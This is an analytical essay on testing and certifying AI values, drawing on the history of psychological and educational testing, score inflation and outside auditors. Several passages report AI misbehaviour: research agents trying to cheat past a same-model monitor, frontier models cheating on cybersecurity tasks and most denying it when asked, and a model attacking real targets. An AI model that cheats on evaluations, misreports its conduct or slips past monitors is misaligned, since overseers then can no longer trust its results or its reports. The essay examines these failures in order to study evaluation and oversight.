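In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the better methods had not eliminated the problem.

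There is also some evidence that training for a test can bring improvements that carry over to other tests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported an experiment in which Claude worked as a researcher, training other models to do better on public tests of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen while developing them, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

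Claude usually had to improve results on three to five tests of the same failure at once. This probably reduced score inflation, because several tests cover more of a quality than one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) limits its conclusion to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic also did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

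Some of the AI agents doing the research tried to cheat, as some of Chicago's teachers had. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It may have missed some, because the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that was doing the research.

### Training on China's question bank

Section 5.1 of China's standard for chatbots, issued by the Standardization Administration of China and its partner agency, lets a provider use a bank of risky questions to "optimize the model" and then test it again. The formal safety assessment uses a second bank, but neither section 5.1 nor the instructions for that bank require the two to contain different questions.

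Suppose that a model gives acceptable answers to 80 percent of risky questions. After training, it answers every question in the training bank acceptably, and 84 percent of new ones. If 37.5 percent of the assessment questions come from the training bank, its expected score is:

0.375 × 100 + 0.625 × 84 = 90 percent

That is exactly the pass mark. With more overlap, the model would probably pass, even though it would still answer 16 percent of new questions unacceptably. Monthly updates to the assessment bank could reduce the overlap, but the instructions don't specify how many questions a provider must replace.

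Training on known failures is still sensible. If many users ask the same forbidden question, teaching the model to handle it prevents real violations, and the test may cover much of what the regulator cares about. This training is weaker against discrimination, which can affect a reference letter or housing advice as well as answers to questions about prejudice. The problem is reusing the same questions to measure how well the training worked.

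### How to tell improvement from inflation

A certifier could adapt the method of Koretz and colleagues by testing a model before and after training, on both the familiar test and an unfamiliar test of the same value. A new version of the familiar test might miss inflated scores, so the unfamiliar test should differ more, for example by giving the model a long task instead of a short question. The certifier should also give both tests to models whose developers trained for neither, to find out whether one test is harder.

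Suppose both tests are equally hard, and training cuts misbehaviour by 19 percentage points on the familiar test but by 3 on the unfamiliar one. Then only about a sixth of the improvement has carried over. If misbehaviour instead falls by about the same amount on both, the training has probably changed more than the model's response to one kind of test.

Records of how a system behaves in use provide another check. If a new version really is more honest, users should catch it making fewer false statements than the old version when both do similar work. These records can show fairly quickly whether a common fault has become less frequent, but a rare fault, such as an attack on an outside system, may not appear for months in either version.

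The certifier also needs to know what the developer trained on, because even a newly written test may resemble thousands of training examples. The new form of Test B, for example, resembled lessons pupils had already had.

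## Who should write, keep and check the test?

Keeping a test's questions secret makes the test harder to train for, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in it. American psychologists never fully resolved this conflict. They published standards that nobody enforced, and publishers kept most of their questions private until a 1979 New York law required them to disclose questions from admissions tests. Most published safety results for AI systems still come from their developers, though some outside bodies now test them. An outside tester has less reason to hide a bad result, but it can still use an invalid test.

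### Why psychologists rejected a seal of approval

Before psychologists had common standards for tests, an ethics committee of the American Psychological Association (APA) suggested a seal of approval for good ones. Lee Cronbach chaired the committee that wrote the 1954 standards. In a talk published by the National Academies some 40 years later, he recalled that his committee had rejected the seal from the start. He said that any test has many possible uses, and no seal could separate the sound uses from the rest. If the profession certified "Test X for Use 8", psychologists might think they shouldn't try it for uses 7 and 9. Cronbach wanted them to try any reasonable use and check the results.

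His committee instead listed the questions a publisher should answer, so that trained users could decide whether a test suited their purpose. This made sense for researchers, who can try out a test without acting on the scores. It was riskier when the users were schools and employers, because discouraging untested uses would have protected the people they tested.

The committee also found it hard to criticize a prominent colleague. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) examines an encounter between Cronbach and the personality psychologist Gordon Allport. An early draft of the standards used Allport's Study of Values as an example of a test without enough evidence. The test was supposed to identify people who pursued truth by reasoning, but its questions showed only whether they endorsed reason in principle. Allport, a former APA president, objected, and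 the committee dropped the example. By contrast, a prison psychologist in Ohio learned only after publication that the standards criticized his test, and the committee changed nothing. The criticism of Allport's test would also apply to a questionnaire that asks a chatbot whether it endorses honesty.

### What the standards couldn't stop

The APA could at most expel a member who ignored the standards, and the other two associations behind them had no way to enforce them. Many school administrators and teachers had never heard of the standards, according to the National Research Council's 1998 *Potential Strategies for Promoting Appropriate Test Use*.

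Even a publisher's own warnings had little force. In its guide to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a widely used school test, the publisher told schools not to make a child repeat a grade because of a test score alone. School officials could ignore the warning, and a publisher that refused to sell to them would lose the business to a competitor. In 1977 a court let South Carolina use fixed cut scores on a teachers' examination, although its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), had told the court that this was improper.

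In Cronbach's experience, people usually looked closely at a testing programme only after a political fight or a public relations disaster. During the 1980s, the US Department of Education ranked the states by their average SAT scores, even though students chose whether to take the test. Psychologists objected repeatedly, but the department kept publishing the rankings.

Oscar Buros tried to inform buyers instead. In 1938 he began publishing a yearbook of frank reviews of commercial tests, and he edited it for the next 40 years. He also wanted to found an organization to evaluate tests, but he never raised the money. The Buros Center for Testing, which continues the reviews, now also advises testing programmes as clients. Its reviews can help a careful buyer, but they can't stop publishers from selling bad tests or schools from misusing good ones.

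In *By All Measures*, the education researcher George Madaus (1992) pointed out that Americans regulated cat food and power tools but hardly regulated tests. The country was then considering a national testing system, with a council to set its guidelines. Madaus argued that the council couldn't impartially oversee its own work, and that a separate auditor should monitor both the tests and their consequences. In a later version of the proposal, the auditor would hold public forums, sponsor research and publish its judgments, but would not license tests or award a seal of approval.

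The National Research Council thought the idea of a test auditor worth considering but noted that publishers might not submit their tests, schools might ignore the auditor's judgments, and experts disagree about some testing practices. Researchers can study this disagreement by having several panels judge the same practice independently. If people came to trust the auditor, they might become suspicious of tests it had not reviewed, and anyone suing over a test could cite the auditor's findings.

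Madaus and others also wanted to make the professional standards enforceable. Cronbach opposed this because he doubted that anyone could write rules definite enough to enforce but general enough to cover even one area of testing. He also expected evidence about the new school assessments to arrive about two years after they began to affect pupils.

### Secret questions and public mistakes

Ten employees of the power company Detroit Edison applied for six vacancies. None passed the company's aptitude test, so it hired outsiders, as VanHofwegen recounts in *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*. The employees' union asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each person's scores. The company offered to show the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union, but the National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give them directly to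 the union.

In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that the order went too far. The company had evidence that its tests were valid and that they depended on secrecy, and the Court thought the union might accidentally leak the questions. The Court also let the company withhold scores linked to employees' names unless those employees consented. The company's offer was a sensible compromise, since an expert working for the union could have looked for faults in the questions without making them public.

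New York took the opposite approach the same year with a "truth-in-testing" law, which required the publishers of admissions tests to file their questions and validity studies with the state and let students obtain the questions and correct answers. ETS had opposed the law because of the cost and because publishers reuse questions to keep scores comparable from year to year, according to Education Week (1981). But the sponsors of the main admissions tests soon extended disclosure to students across the country.

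Disclosure did cause problems. Education Week (1990) reported that the College Board offered the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere because it couldn't reuse published questions. In 1990 a federal judge ruled that the disclosure requirement conflicted with the copyright in the medical schools' admissions test (Walsh, *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules*, 1990). New York now makes many exceptions, and the medical schools' association has to file only one version of its test every four years.

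Outsiders did find mistakes. In October 1980 about 830,000 students took the Preliminary SAT (PSAT). One question was how many faces would be exposed if two pyramids were joined at matching faces, and the official answer was seven. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, built a model to check his answer after learning that the examiners had marked it wrong, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*. The correct answer was five, because in two places a face of one pyramid lay flush with a face of the other and formed a single face.

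ETS raised almost 250,000 scores. A Harvard graduate student then showed that a third answer, eight, was correct if one pyramid went inside the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported that ETS agreed but gave no credit for it because the test was "not intended for math professors".

In *Pyramid Power*, an ETS report, Wainer (1981) examined the answers of nearly all 830,000 students and found that even a detailed statistical analysis would not have revealed the mistake. Someone had to think about the question itself, because most good students had probably made the same assumption as the examiners, so the question would have seemed to work well.

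Such errors were rare. By 1990, students had made hundreds of challenges to ETS tests. About a dozen had succeeded, and four had led to rescoring, according to FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing. But a single error could affect many people. In 1997 another 17-year-old found a mistake in an SAT algebra question that had lowered the scores of an estimated 45,000 students, Tes (1997) reported. *PSAT scores raised to fix error* (Li, 2003) reports that a teacher's challenge to a PSAT writing question later raised almost 500,000 scores.

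Only about 6 percent of SAT takers paid the $10 fee to see their test booklet, and the College Board said that most of them were high scorers from affluent families. Students who challenged an answer could show that the official answer was wrong, but not whether the SAT predicted success at college.

### Choosing questions by racial gap

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued ETS and the Illinois insurance department to change which questions appeared on the licensing exam for insurance agents, arguing that the exam unfairly excluded Black applicants. The parties settled in 1984, as Toch reported in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (1984).

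ETS agreed to prefer questions that met two conditions. At least 40 percent of test-takers had to answer the question correctly, both overall and among Black and white test-takers separately, and the rates for those two groups had to differ by less than 15 percentage points. ETS could use other questions only when it ran short of these. It also agreed to publish annual results, including the share of each racial group that answered each question correctly, which it had never done before.

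Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who advised Golden Rule, argued that when two questions cover the same subject and are equally difficult, there is no good reason to choose the one with the larger racial gap in results. ETS's lawyer called it an "unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude that a question is biased because racial groups perform differently on it.

ETS's objection is strong, and the procedure could even favour worse questions. Suppose that one group knows less about insurance than another, by one standard deviation on average, and that 60 percent of the better-prepared group answer each of two fair questions correctly:

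| How strongly a correct answer depends on knowledge of insurance (correlation) | Better-prepared group correct | Other group correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6 | 60% | 36% | 24 points |
| .3 | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

The Golden Rule procedure would reject the first question and accept the second, even though the first is a better measure of what an agent knows. A test built this way would need more questions to be equally reliable. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) reports that the procedure was ineffective at detecting biased SAT questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

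Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) later defended the settlement in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*. They argued that psychologists had no agreed definition of bias and no effective way to remove it, so a practical rule was better than waiting. They also reported significant evidence that the settlement worked. But all three had worked for Golden Rule in the case, and a smaller racial gap would not by itself show that the examination had become better at choosing competent agents.

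The publication requirement was easier to defend because it let outsiders look for suspicious questions without assuming that every gap was a fault. If the designers of a neutrality test for chatbots dropped every question on which different companies' models disagreed, they would repeat the mistake of the Golden Rule procedure. The companies might complain less, but the test would lose many of the questions most likely to reveal a political lean.

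### Four ways to test an AI system

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests its own model | Anthropic's alignment assessments | The tester can examine the training and the model's internal activity | The developer chooses the tests and what to publish |
| The vendor discloses documents to the buyer | US memo M-26-04 | It is cheap for the buyer | The buyer depends on the vendor's own tests |
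| The state tests by methods it need not disclose | The General Services Administration's contract clause | Developers can't easily train for the test | Outsiders can't easily find mistakes in the test |
| An outside body tests the model | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gray Swan | The tester isn't judging its own product | Deeper access depends on the developer |

The National Research Council warned that disclosure rules encourage companies to report selectively, especially if no neutral expert checks their reports. Secret government testing avoids that problem but is harder to justify than Detroit Edison's secrecy. Detroit Edison had evidence that its tests were valid and offered to let the other side's expert examine them. The US contract clause doesn't expressly require officials to have such evidence or make such an offer.

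AISI tests models before release and can warn people about them, but it cannot block them because it is not a regulator. In July 2026 it reported results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own tests on 1 December 2026. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, but withhold the questions to keep them out of training data. The tracker's 17 benchmarks include one for ideological bias, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

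In Gray Swan's 25-scenario test of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These figures don't contradict AISI's, because the models and tasks were different, and a model that cheats at least once may still cheat rarely. But readers would think that every leading model cheats if they saw only AISI's headline result, or that the best ones hardly ever do if they saw only the top of Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan may also want to sell its services to the developers it ranks, which would give it a reason to avoid offending them.

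Governments and companies have made few firm promises about outside testing. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer that signed could still argue that outside testing wasn't appropriate for a particular model.

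Some proposals would have the state approve private auditors. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection against lawsuits over injuries. This protection would give developers a reason to submit their models, an incentive Madaus's auditor could not offer. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, a strict one might lose business to a lenient one, much as a test publisher would lose sales by refusing schools that misused its tests.

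### How much does independence help?

There are good reasons to want an outside tester. Integrity tests, for example, looked much better in their publishers' studies than in other people's. But if the test is poor, even an honest certifier's results will mean little.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 imaginary AI systems, 200 of them bad, and a test that 95 percent of the good ones pass. Suppose that developers who test their own systems hide half of the failures and report them as passes, while an independent tester reports every failure. The table shows what share of the systems reported as passing would be bad:

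| Test | Developers hide half of the failures | Independent tester reports all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of bad systems | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Catches 90% of bad systems | 12.4% | 2.6% |

Independence lowers the share of bad systems by only about two percentage points with the weak test, but by almost ten with the strong test. It therefore helps most when the test already works, and hiring an outside laboratory is a poor substitute for checking whether the test works.

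A certifier can also be independent of developers but still depend on the government that sets the criteria. A private laboratory applying China's list of 31 risks would be an example.

### What a tester should publish

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series of posts by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, looked at certification in fields such as aviation and health care. It found that credible schemes explain their goals and definitions, how they carry out assessments and what the results mean. The National Research Council's suggested label for school tests would also have shown parents who, if anyone, had validated the test for its intended use.

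A certifier of AI values should publish this information along with the exact configuration it tested and the number of runs. It should also disclose who paid for the work and whether the developer could delay or veto publication.

Others need to be able to check the grading as well. Cronbach described a school assessment in which two scorers agreed on 60 percent of the papers. Its organizers might have called that accurate, but 45 percent of the pupils had received a 3, so a second scorer who gave every paper a 3 without reading it would have agreed 45 percent of the time. Tests of chatbots could have the same problem. If 95 percent of a model's answers are acceptable, a program that approves everything will agree with a careful human grader on 95 percent of them. The certifier should report how often its graders catch the unacceptable answers and publish examples of answers they disagreed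 about.

The questions are harder to publish, because developers could train on them. A certifier could keep the current questions secret and release them, with the model's answers and the scoring rules, once it stopped using them. On the day of the test, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a word. Anyone could later use the hash to check that the released questions were the ones used in the test. Developers would still learn what kind of question to expect, so the certifier would need to change the format from time to time as well as the wording.

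This would not help a developer that failed and wanted to challenge the result immediately. The certifier could let an expert chosen by the developer inspect the current questions in confidence, as Detroit Edison offered to do for its union. The expert would need enough time and access to rerun parts of the test, since some faults appear only when the wording or format changes.

New York's current law also requires publishers to keep a file of challenges to their questions and their replies, and to give a copy to anyone who asks (New York State Senate, *Disclosure of test contents*). A certifier could keep a similar file for the questions it releases, and record which results it changed after a successful challenge.

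## What counts against carrying the warning over to AI?

Institutions trusted many psychological tests too soon, but this history doesn't show that they would have chosen better without them. An employer or college that drops a test still has to choose among applicants, and the alternatives have often been worse. AI systems also differ from people in ways that make some of the old problems easier to solve. A laboratory can run the same model 10,000 times and examine its internal activity, and the model has no legal claim to privacy or a job. These are good reasons not to reject AI value tests in advance, but an institution still has to show that its own test works.

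### Formulas against experts

In 1954 Paul Meehl, later Cronbach's co-author, published a book on how to combine facts about a person into a prediction. A parole board, for example, may know a prisoner's age, offence and record. An expert can weigh these facts and form an impression, or a clerk can put them into a formula that always treats the same facts the same way.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe what they believe was the earliest comparison of the two methods, published by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees and counted the favourable ones. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and could leave hard cases undecided. When two of them predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time,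 compared with 76 percent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count, according to passages from Meehl's book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

Another study found that counsellors predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota no more accurately than a clerk did, despite having more information. The clerk used only each student's high school rank and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both, along with several other tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, while the counsellors' correlated .35 and .69.

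Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He was cautious because the studies predicted only a few kinds of outcome and often gave little information about the experts' skill. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the expert, even though the expert usually had more information. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that experts did relatively worse when they had interview data. Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas giving every fact equal weight could beat expert intuition.

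Experts can still supply useful facts even when they combine them badly. In one study that Meehl described, skilled readers of case files could not predict which clients would make progress. But a crude formula that combined their ratings of more specific points gave scores that correlated .52 with progress in 47 new cases.

Meehl's results are a good argument for judging AI systems by a fixed rule. Memo M-26-04 leaves officials to read a vendor's documents and form a view, much as the counsellors did. But researchers could compare formulas with experts only because they knew what happened afterwards, such as which students earned good grades. Few such records exist for AI values, so nobody can yet say what a formula should include or whether it would beat an official. Meehl's formulas also combined several facts, so his results don't support relying on a single test score.

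### Chance differences between studies

Personnel psychologists once thought that a test might work in one workplace and fail in a similar one, and that every employer therefore needed its own validation study. In 1977, Schmidt and Hunter argued that much of the variation in results between studies was sampling error, caused by chance differences in which workers each study included.

Suppose a test's true validity coefficient is .25 in every workplace, and each study covers 70 workers. The standard deviation of the results from chance alone is about:

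(1 − 0.25²) ÷ √(70 − 1) = 0.11

About two-thirds of the studies would report a coefficient between .14 and .36, and one in 20 would fall outside .03 to .47. A little under half would not be statistically significant. Someone who read the studies one at a time would conclude that the test worked in some places and not others, although it worked equally well in all of them.

Researchers can estimate how much variation is real by subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance they observe. If the reported coefficients have a standard deviation of .15, their variance is .0225. Chance accounts for about .0127, more than half, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about .10. Studies also differ in how reliable their performance ratings are and how widely their workers' scores spread, which would explain some of the rest. Schmidt (1993) recalls the bold hypothesis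 of 1977 that removing every such distortion might leave no real variation between workplaces.

This helped employers who couldn't afford the studies that *Albemarle* seemed to require, because a small firm could rely on evidence pooled from many others. It also meant that a mistake in the pooled figure would affect every firm that relied on it.

### From .51 to .31

The most influential pooled figures came from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (1998), which put the validity coefficient of general mental ability tests at .51. This was well above what employers usually saw in their own studies because it was corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings and for range restriction.

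Range restriction arises because an employer can compare scores with performance only for the people it hired. If it hired them partly by the test, most of the low scorers are missing, and the correlation among the rest is smaller than it would be among all applicants. Let r be the correlation among employees and U the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. A standard correction is:

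corrected r = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

The final estimate depends heavily on how much more widely applicants' scores spread than employees' scores. An observed correlation of .25, for example, rises to about .32 after correction for unreliable ratings. It then rises to .46 if applicants' scores spread 50 percent more widely, but only to .34 if they spread 6 percent more widely.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why they had concluded a year earlier that the usual corrections were too large. Researchers normally know how widely applicants' scores vary only from studies that tested people before hiring them. But about 80 percent of validation studies test existing employees, whom the firm usually chose by some other method. Those employees' scores probably vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do,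 so applying a correction from the first kind of study to the second exaggerates the result.

Their estimates were lower for most methods:

| Method of selection | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Level that about nine in ten settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
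| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

The last column shows that a good deal of real variation between settings probably remains, contrary to the 1977 hypothesis. Sackett and colleagues advise thinking of structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24".

Newer studies found even lower correlations between ability tests and job performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of .16 before correction. An earlier version of the analysis had corrected the same average to .23. One possible reason is that fewer jobs are now in manufacturing and more depend on teamwork.

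Critics objected that Sackett and colleagues had assumed that range restriction had a small effect instead of measuring it. Existing employees can also have a narrow range of scores, because firms dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, and records from the General Aptitude Test Battery seemed to show this. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered with newer data from the same battery, covering about 38,000 people. Hunter had estimated from the older data that applicants' scores spread about 50 percent more widely than employees' scores, but the same method gave a difference of 6 percent in the newer data.

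That reply is strong evidence against a large correction, but the dispute continues. Several of the leading critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). On the other side, the University of Surrey (2024) describes a proposal by Woods and Patterson to immediately give ability tests less weight in graduate and professional hiring, and perhaps remove them later.

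Employers had relied for 24 years on a figure that was probably much too high, and one reviewer of the 2022 paper asked why nobody had published the revision 40 years earlier. But even after the revision, ability tests did better than unstructured interviews. The methods that beat them were mostly other standardized ones that sampled the job itself, such as asking every applicant the same questions about relevant work. This favours testing AI systems on realistic samples of their intended work, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations, over giving them questionnaires about general values.

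Dropping a test can also reduce predictive accuracy less than the test's supporters expect. Sackett and colleagues calculated how well six methods together predict performance, with and without the ability test. Leaving it out lowered the combined coefficient from .66 to .46 using the older estimates, but only from .61 to .56 using the new ones.

### The SAT's departure and return

Many American colleges stopped requiring the SAT when the pandemic closed test centres in 2020, and some later brought it back. This was a rough natural experiment in what happens when institutions select students without requiring a test.

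The University of California gave up the most evidence when it dropped its admissions tests. A faculty task force had found that scores predicted first-year grades at the university better than high school grades did, and the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, recommended keeping the SAT and ACT. The Regents, who govern the university, voted unanimously to drop them, as Piedmont Exedra's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* recounts. Opponents considered the tests unfair to poorer students and to Black and Hispanic students. A 2021 legal settlement then committed the university to ignoring scores even if applicants sent them.

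The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) restored its testing requirement in March 2022. Stuart Schmill, its dean of admissions, said that scores, especially in mathematics, significantly improved MIT's predictions of who would do well there. All MIT students must pass demanding courses in calculus and physics. Schmill added that scores helped MIT find able applicants whose schools offered no advanced courses. But the announcement gave no validity coefficients, so outsiders had little evidence to check.

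Dartmouth College published more evidence when it restored its testing requirement in February 2024. Four of its professors found that SAT scores accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in first-year grades and high school grades for about 9 percent, which correspond to correlations of about .47 and .30. They also found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in. Even a score below Dartmouth's average can be impressive when it comes from a student at a school with few resources.

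The comparison with high school grades partly reflects range restriction. Nearly everyone at Dartmouth had excellent high school grades, so the small differences among those grades could predict little. Still, Dartmouth wanted to choose among applicants like these, and the SAT added useful information about them.

UC may soon reverse its decision to drop test scores. A California State Senate (2026) letter in August supported more than 3,000 UC professors who wanted them reinstated. Another California State Senate (2026) letter cited a report that students' preparation at UC San Diego had declined significantly over five years. In November, researchers told the Regents that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted a more diverse pool of applicants since dropping the tests, but that students were less prepared, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements,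 diversity* (2026). But UCLA's retention and graduation rates had risen over the same period, administrators said in Daily Bruin's *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements* (2026).

These results can all be true, because students may arrive less prepared and still graduate if they get more help, choose easier courses or receive more generous grades. The change also coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted schooling, and the San Diego report listed grade inflation and more admissions from poorly funded high schools as other developments in those years. We therefore can't tell from the decline how much difference the SAT would have made.

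UC could learn more from students who took the SAT but were admitted without the university seeing their scores. Comparing those scores with the students' grades would involve less range restriction than Dartmouth's study, because UC didn't select by score. Students who chose to take the test may still differ from those who didn't. A faculty board must report on testing by 12 February 2027, and the Regents will receive recommendations by June, according to the *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu on BOARS undergraduate admissions review*. Applicants for autumn 2027 don't need scores, and the university hasn't decided its policy for 2028, according to its *Undergraduate admissions policies* page.

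The return of the SAT supports using tests that an institution has checked against its own outcomes. It gives less support to a test that has merely stayed in use, since personnel managers kept using personality questionnaires through decades of discouraging evidence. A government that drops a weak test of neutrality will still have to choose among AI vendors, perhaps by price, reputation or political connections, and the test might be better than those. Dartmouth could compare the SAT with its alternatives by looking at first-year grades, but the government would first have to decide what counts as a neutral answer when the AI is in use.

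### What a laboratory can do with a model

Freddie Lee Hall took nine IQ tests in 40 years. A laboratory can give a model the same task thousands of times, each in a new conversation, so practice and fatigue have no effect. It can therefore easily measure reliability and reduce the chance error that caused trouble near Florida's cut score.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build a proposal for certification on repeated trials. A public authority first decides what failure rate is acceptable and in which circumstances. Testers then draw trials at random from those circumstances and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate, without needing access to the inside of the system. One of the tools they use is Hoeffding's inequality. In its simplest form, it gives the number of independent trials needed to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no more than t above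 the observed one:

trials = ln(20) ÷ (2 × t²)

For a margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01), the answer is about 15,000. No psychologist could ask that much of a job applicant. The proposal also separates the political choice of a limit from the technical question of whether a system meets it. Employers who copied a cut score from national norms never made that distinction.

But the limit applies only to the kinds of circumstances the testers sampled. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system, where failure is easier to define than it is for honesty. They cite research in which small changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time, so the trials would have to vary the wording too. Trials alone also can't practically show that a failure is extremely rare. Aircraft makers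 must keep the chance of some failures below one in a billion per hour, and showing this by trials alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

An employer never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which is why psychologists argue about range restriction. A certifier can give a copy of a failed model the same simulated work as a model that passed and see whether it behaves worse. The certifier can also give identical copies different instructions, so that any consistent difference in behaviour must come from the instructions.

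Borsboom and colleagues wanted evidence that the quality being tested causes the score, and access to a model's internal activity could help provide it. Researchers can change part of that activity and see whether the model's answers change, an experiment nobody could run on a cashier's honesty. But they still have to show what the activity means, since polygraph examiners also had measurements from inside the body and mistook fear for lying.

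A failed test is less final for an AI model than for a child taking Terman's tests. The child could be put in a lower class at school for years, but a developer can retrain a model and submit it again. Retraining may only teach the model to pass the test, so it matters that the second test is unfamiliar to the model.

Since a model has no claim to privacy, a certifier can ask it about religion, watch it for weeks and publish every answer, none of which Target could properly do to its applicants. A mistaken failure costs the developer money and the public a useful product, but it doesn't deprive anyone of a livelihood. This can justify a stricter standard. If a mistaken pass does H times as much harm as a mistaken failure, a certifier should refuse any system whose chance of being bad is above:

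1 ÷ (1 + H)

The limit is 50 percent when both mistakes are equally harmful, and just under 5 percent when a mistaken pass is 20 times worse. Among the 1,000 imaginary systems described earlier, 15.6 percent of those that passed the weak test were bad, so a certifier with the lower limit shouldn't admit a system based on that test alone. The strong test would be acceptable, because only 2.6 percent of the systems that passed it were bad.

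### What is harder with a model

An IQ of 100 has meaning because psychologists have tested large samples of people of the same age. There is no comparable population of AI systems. Developers release a few dozen leading models, many of which are revisions of one another, and next year's may be quite different. A model that scores better than 80 percent of today's models on honesty might still be dishonest, and the percentage would change whenever a company released a new model. Pooling studies is also harder. Schmidt and Hunter could assume that workers in one factory resembled workers in another, but it is harder to assume this of AI models. The relationship between what a model said and what it did ran in opposite directions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though both came from the same developer.

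A company can come close to turning a shy chatbot into a boastful one by adding a paragraph to its instructions, whereas an employer can't change an applicant's personality by adding a paragraph to the job description. A certificate for the model alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the finished product behaves.

AI models are also replaced faster than evidence about them accumulates. UC is still debating the effects of a decision it made in 2020. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets in July 2026, and by 9 November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, two versions later. A certifier can repeat its own tests on a new version within days, but it can't collect a year of evidence about how a model behaves in use if customers will abandon that model in six months. If it relies on the old version's record, it has to show that the new version is similar enough to the old one.

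The biggest difference is in how mistakes spread. Suppose an employer hires 1,000 people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being seriously dishonest. About 20 will be dishonest on average, and usually between 12 and 28. Now suppose the employer uses 1,000 copies of one model that has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest. The average is still 20, but there is a 98 percent chance that no copies are dishonest and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 are. The employer can plan for about 20 dishonest people with audits and supervision by honest colleagues. If every copy has the same fault, using one copy to supervise another may not help.

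A fault shared by every copy of a model is easier to correct once someone finds it, because the developer can replace all the copies with a better version. Until then, the harm grows with the number of users, so a small remaining chance of a bad disposition matters more in a widely used model than in any one employee.

### Borrowing the tests or the standards of proof

In *Position* (2026, first released in July 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests for AI. They compare giving AI a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

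Their argument rests on how psychologists construct a test. They model each answer roughly like this:

answer = starting level + loading × trait + error

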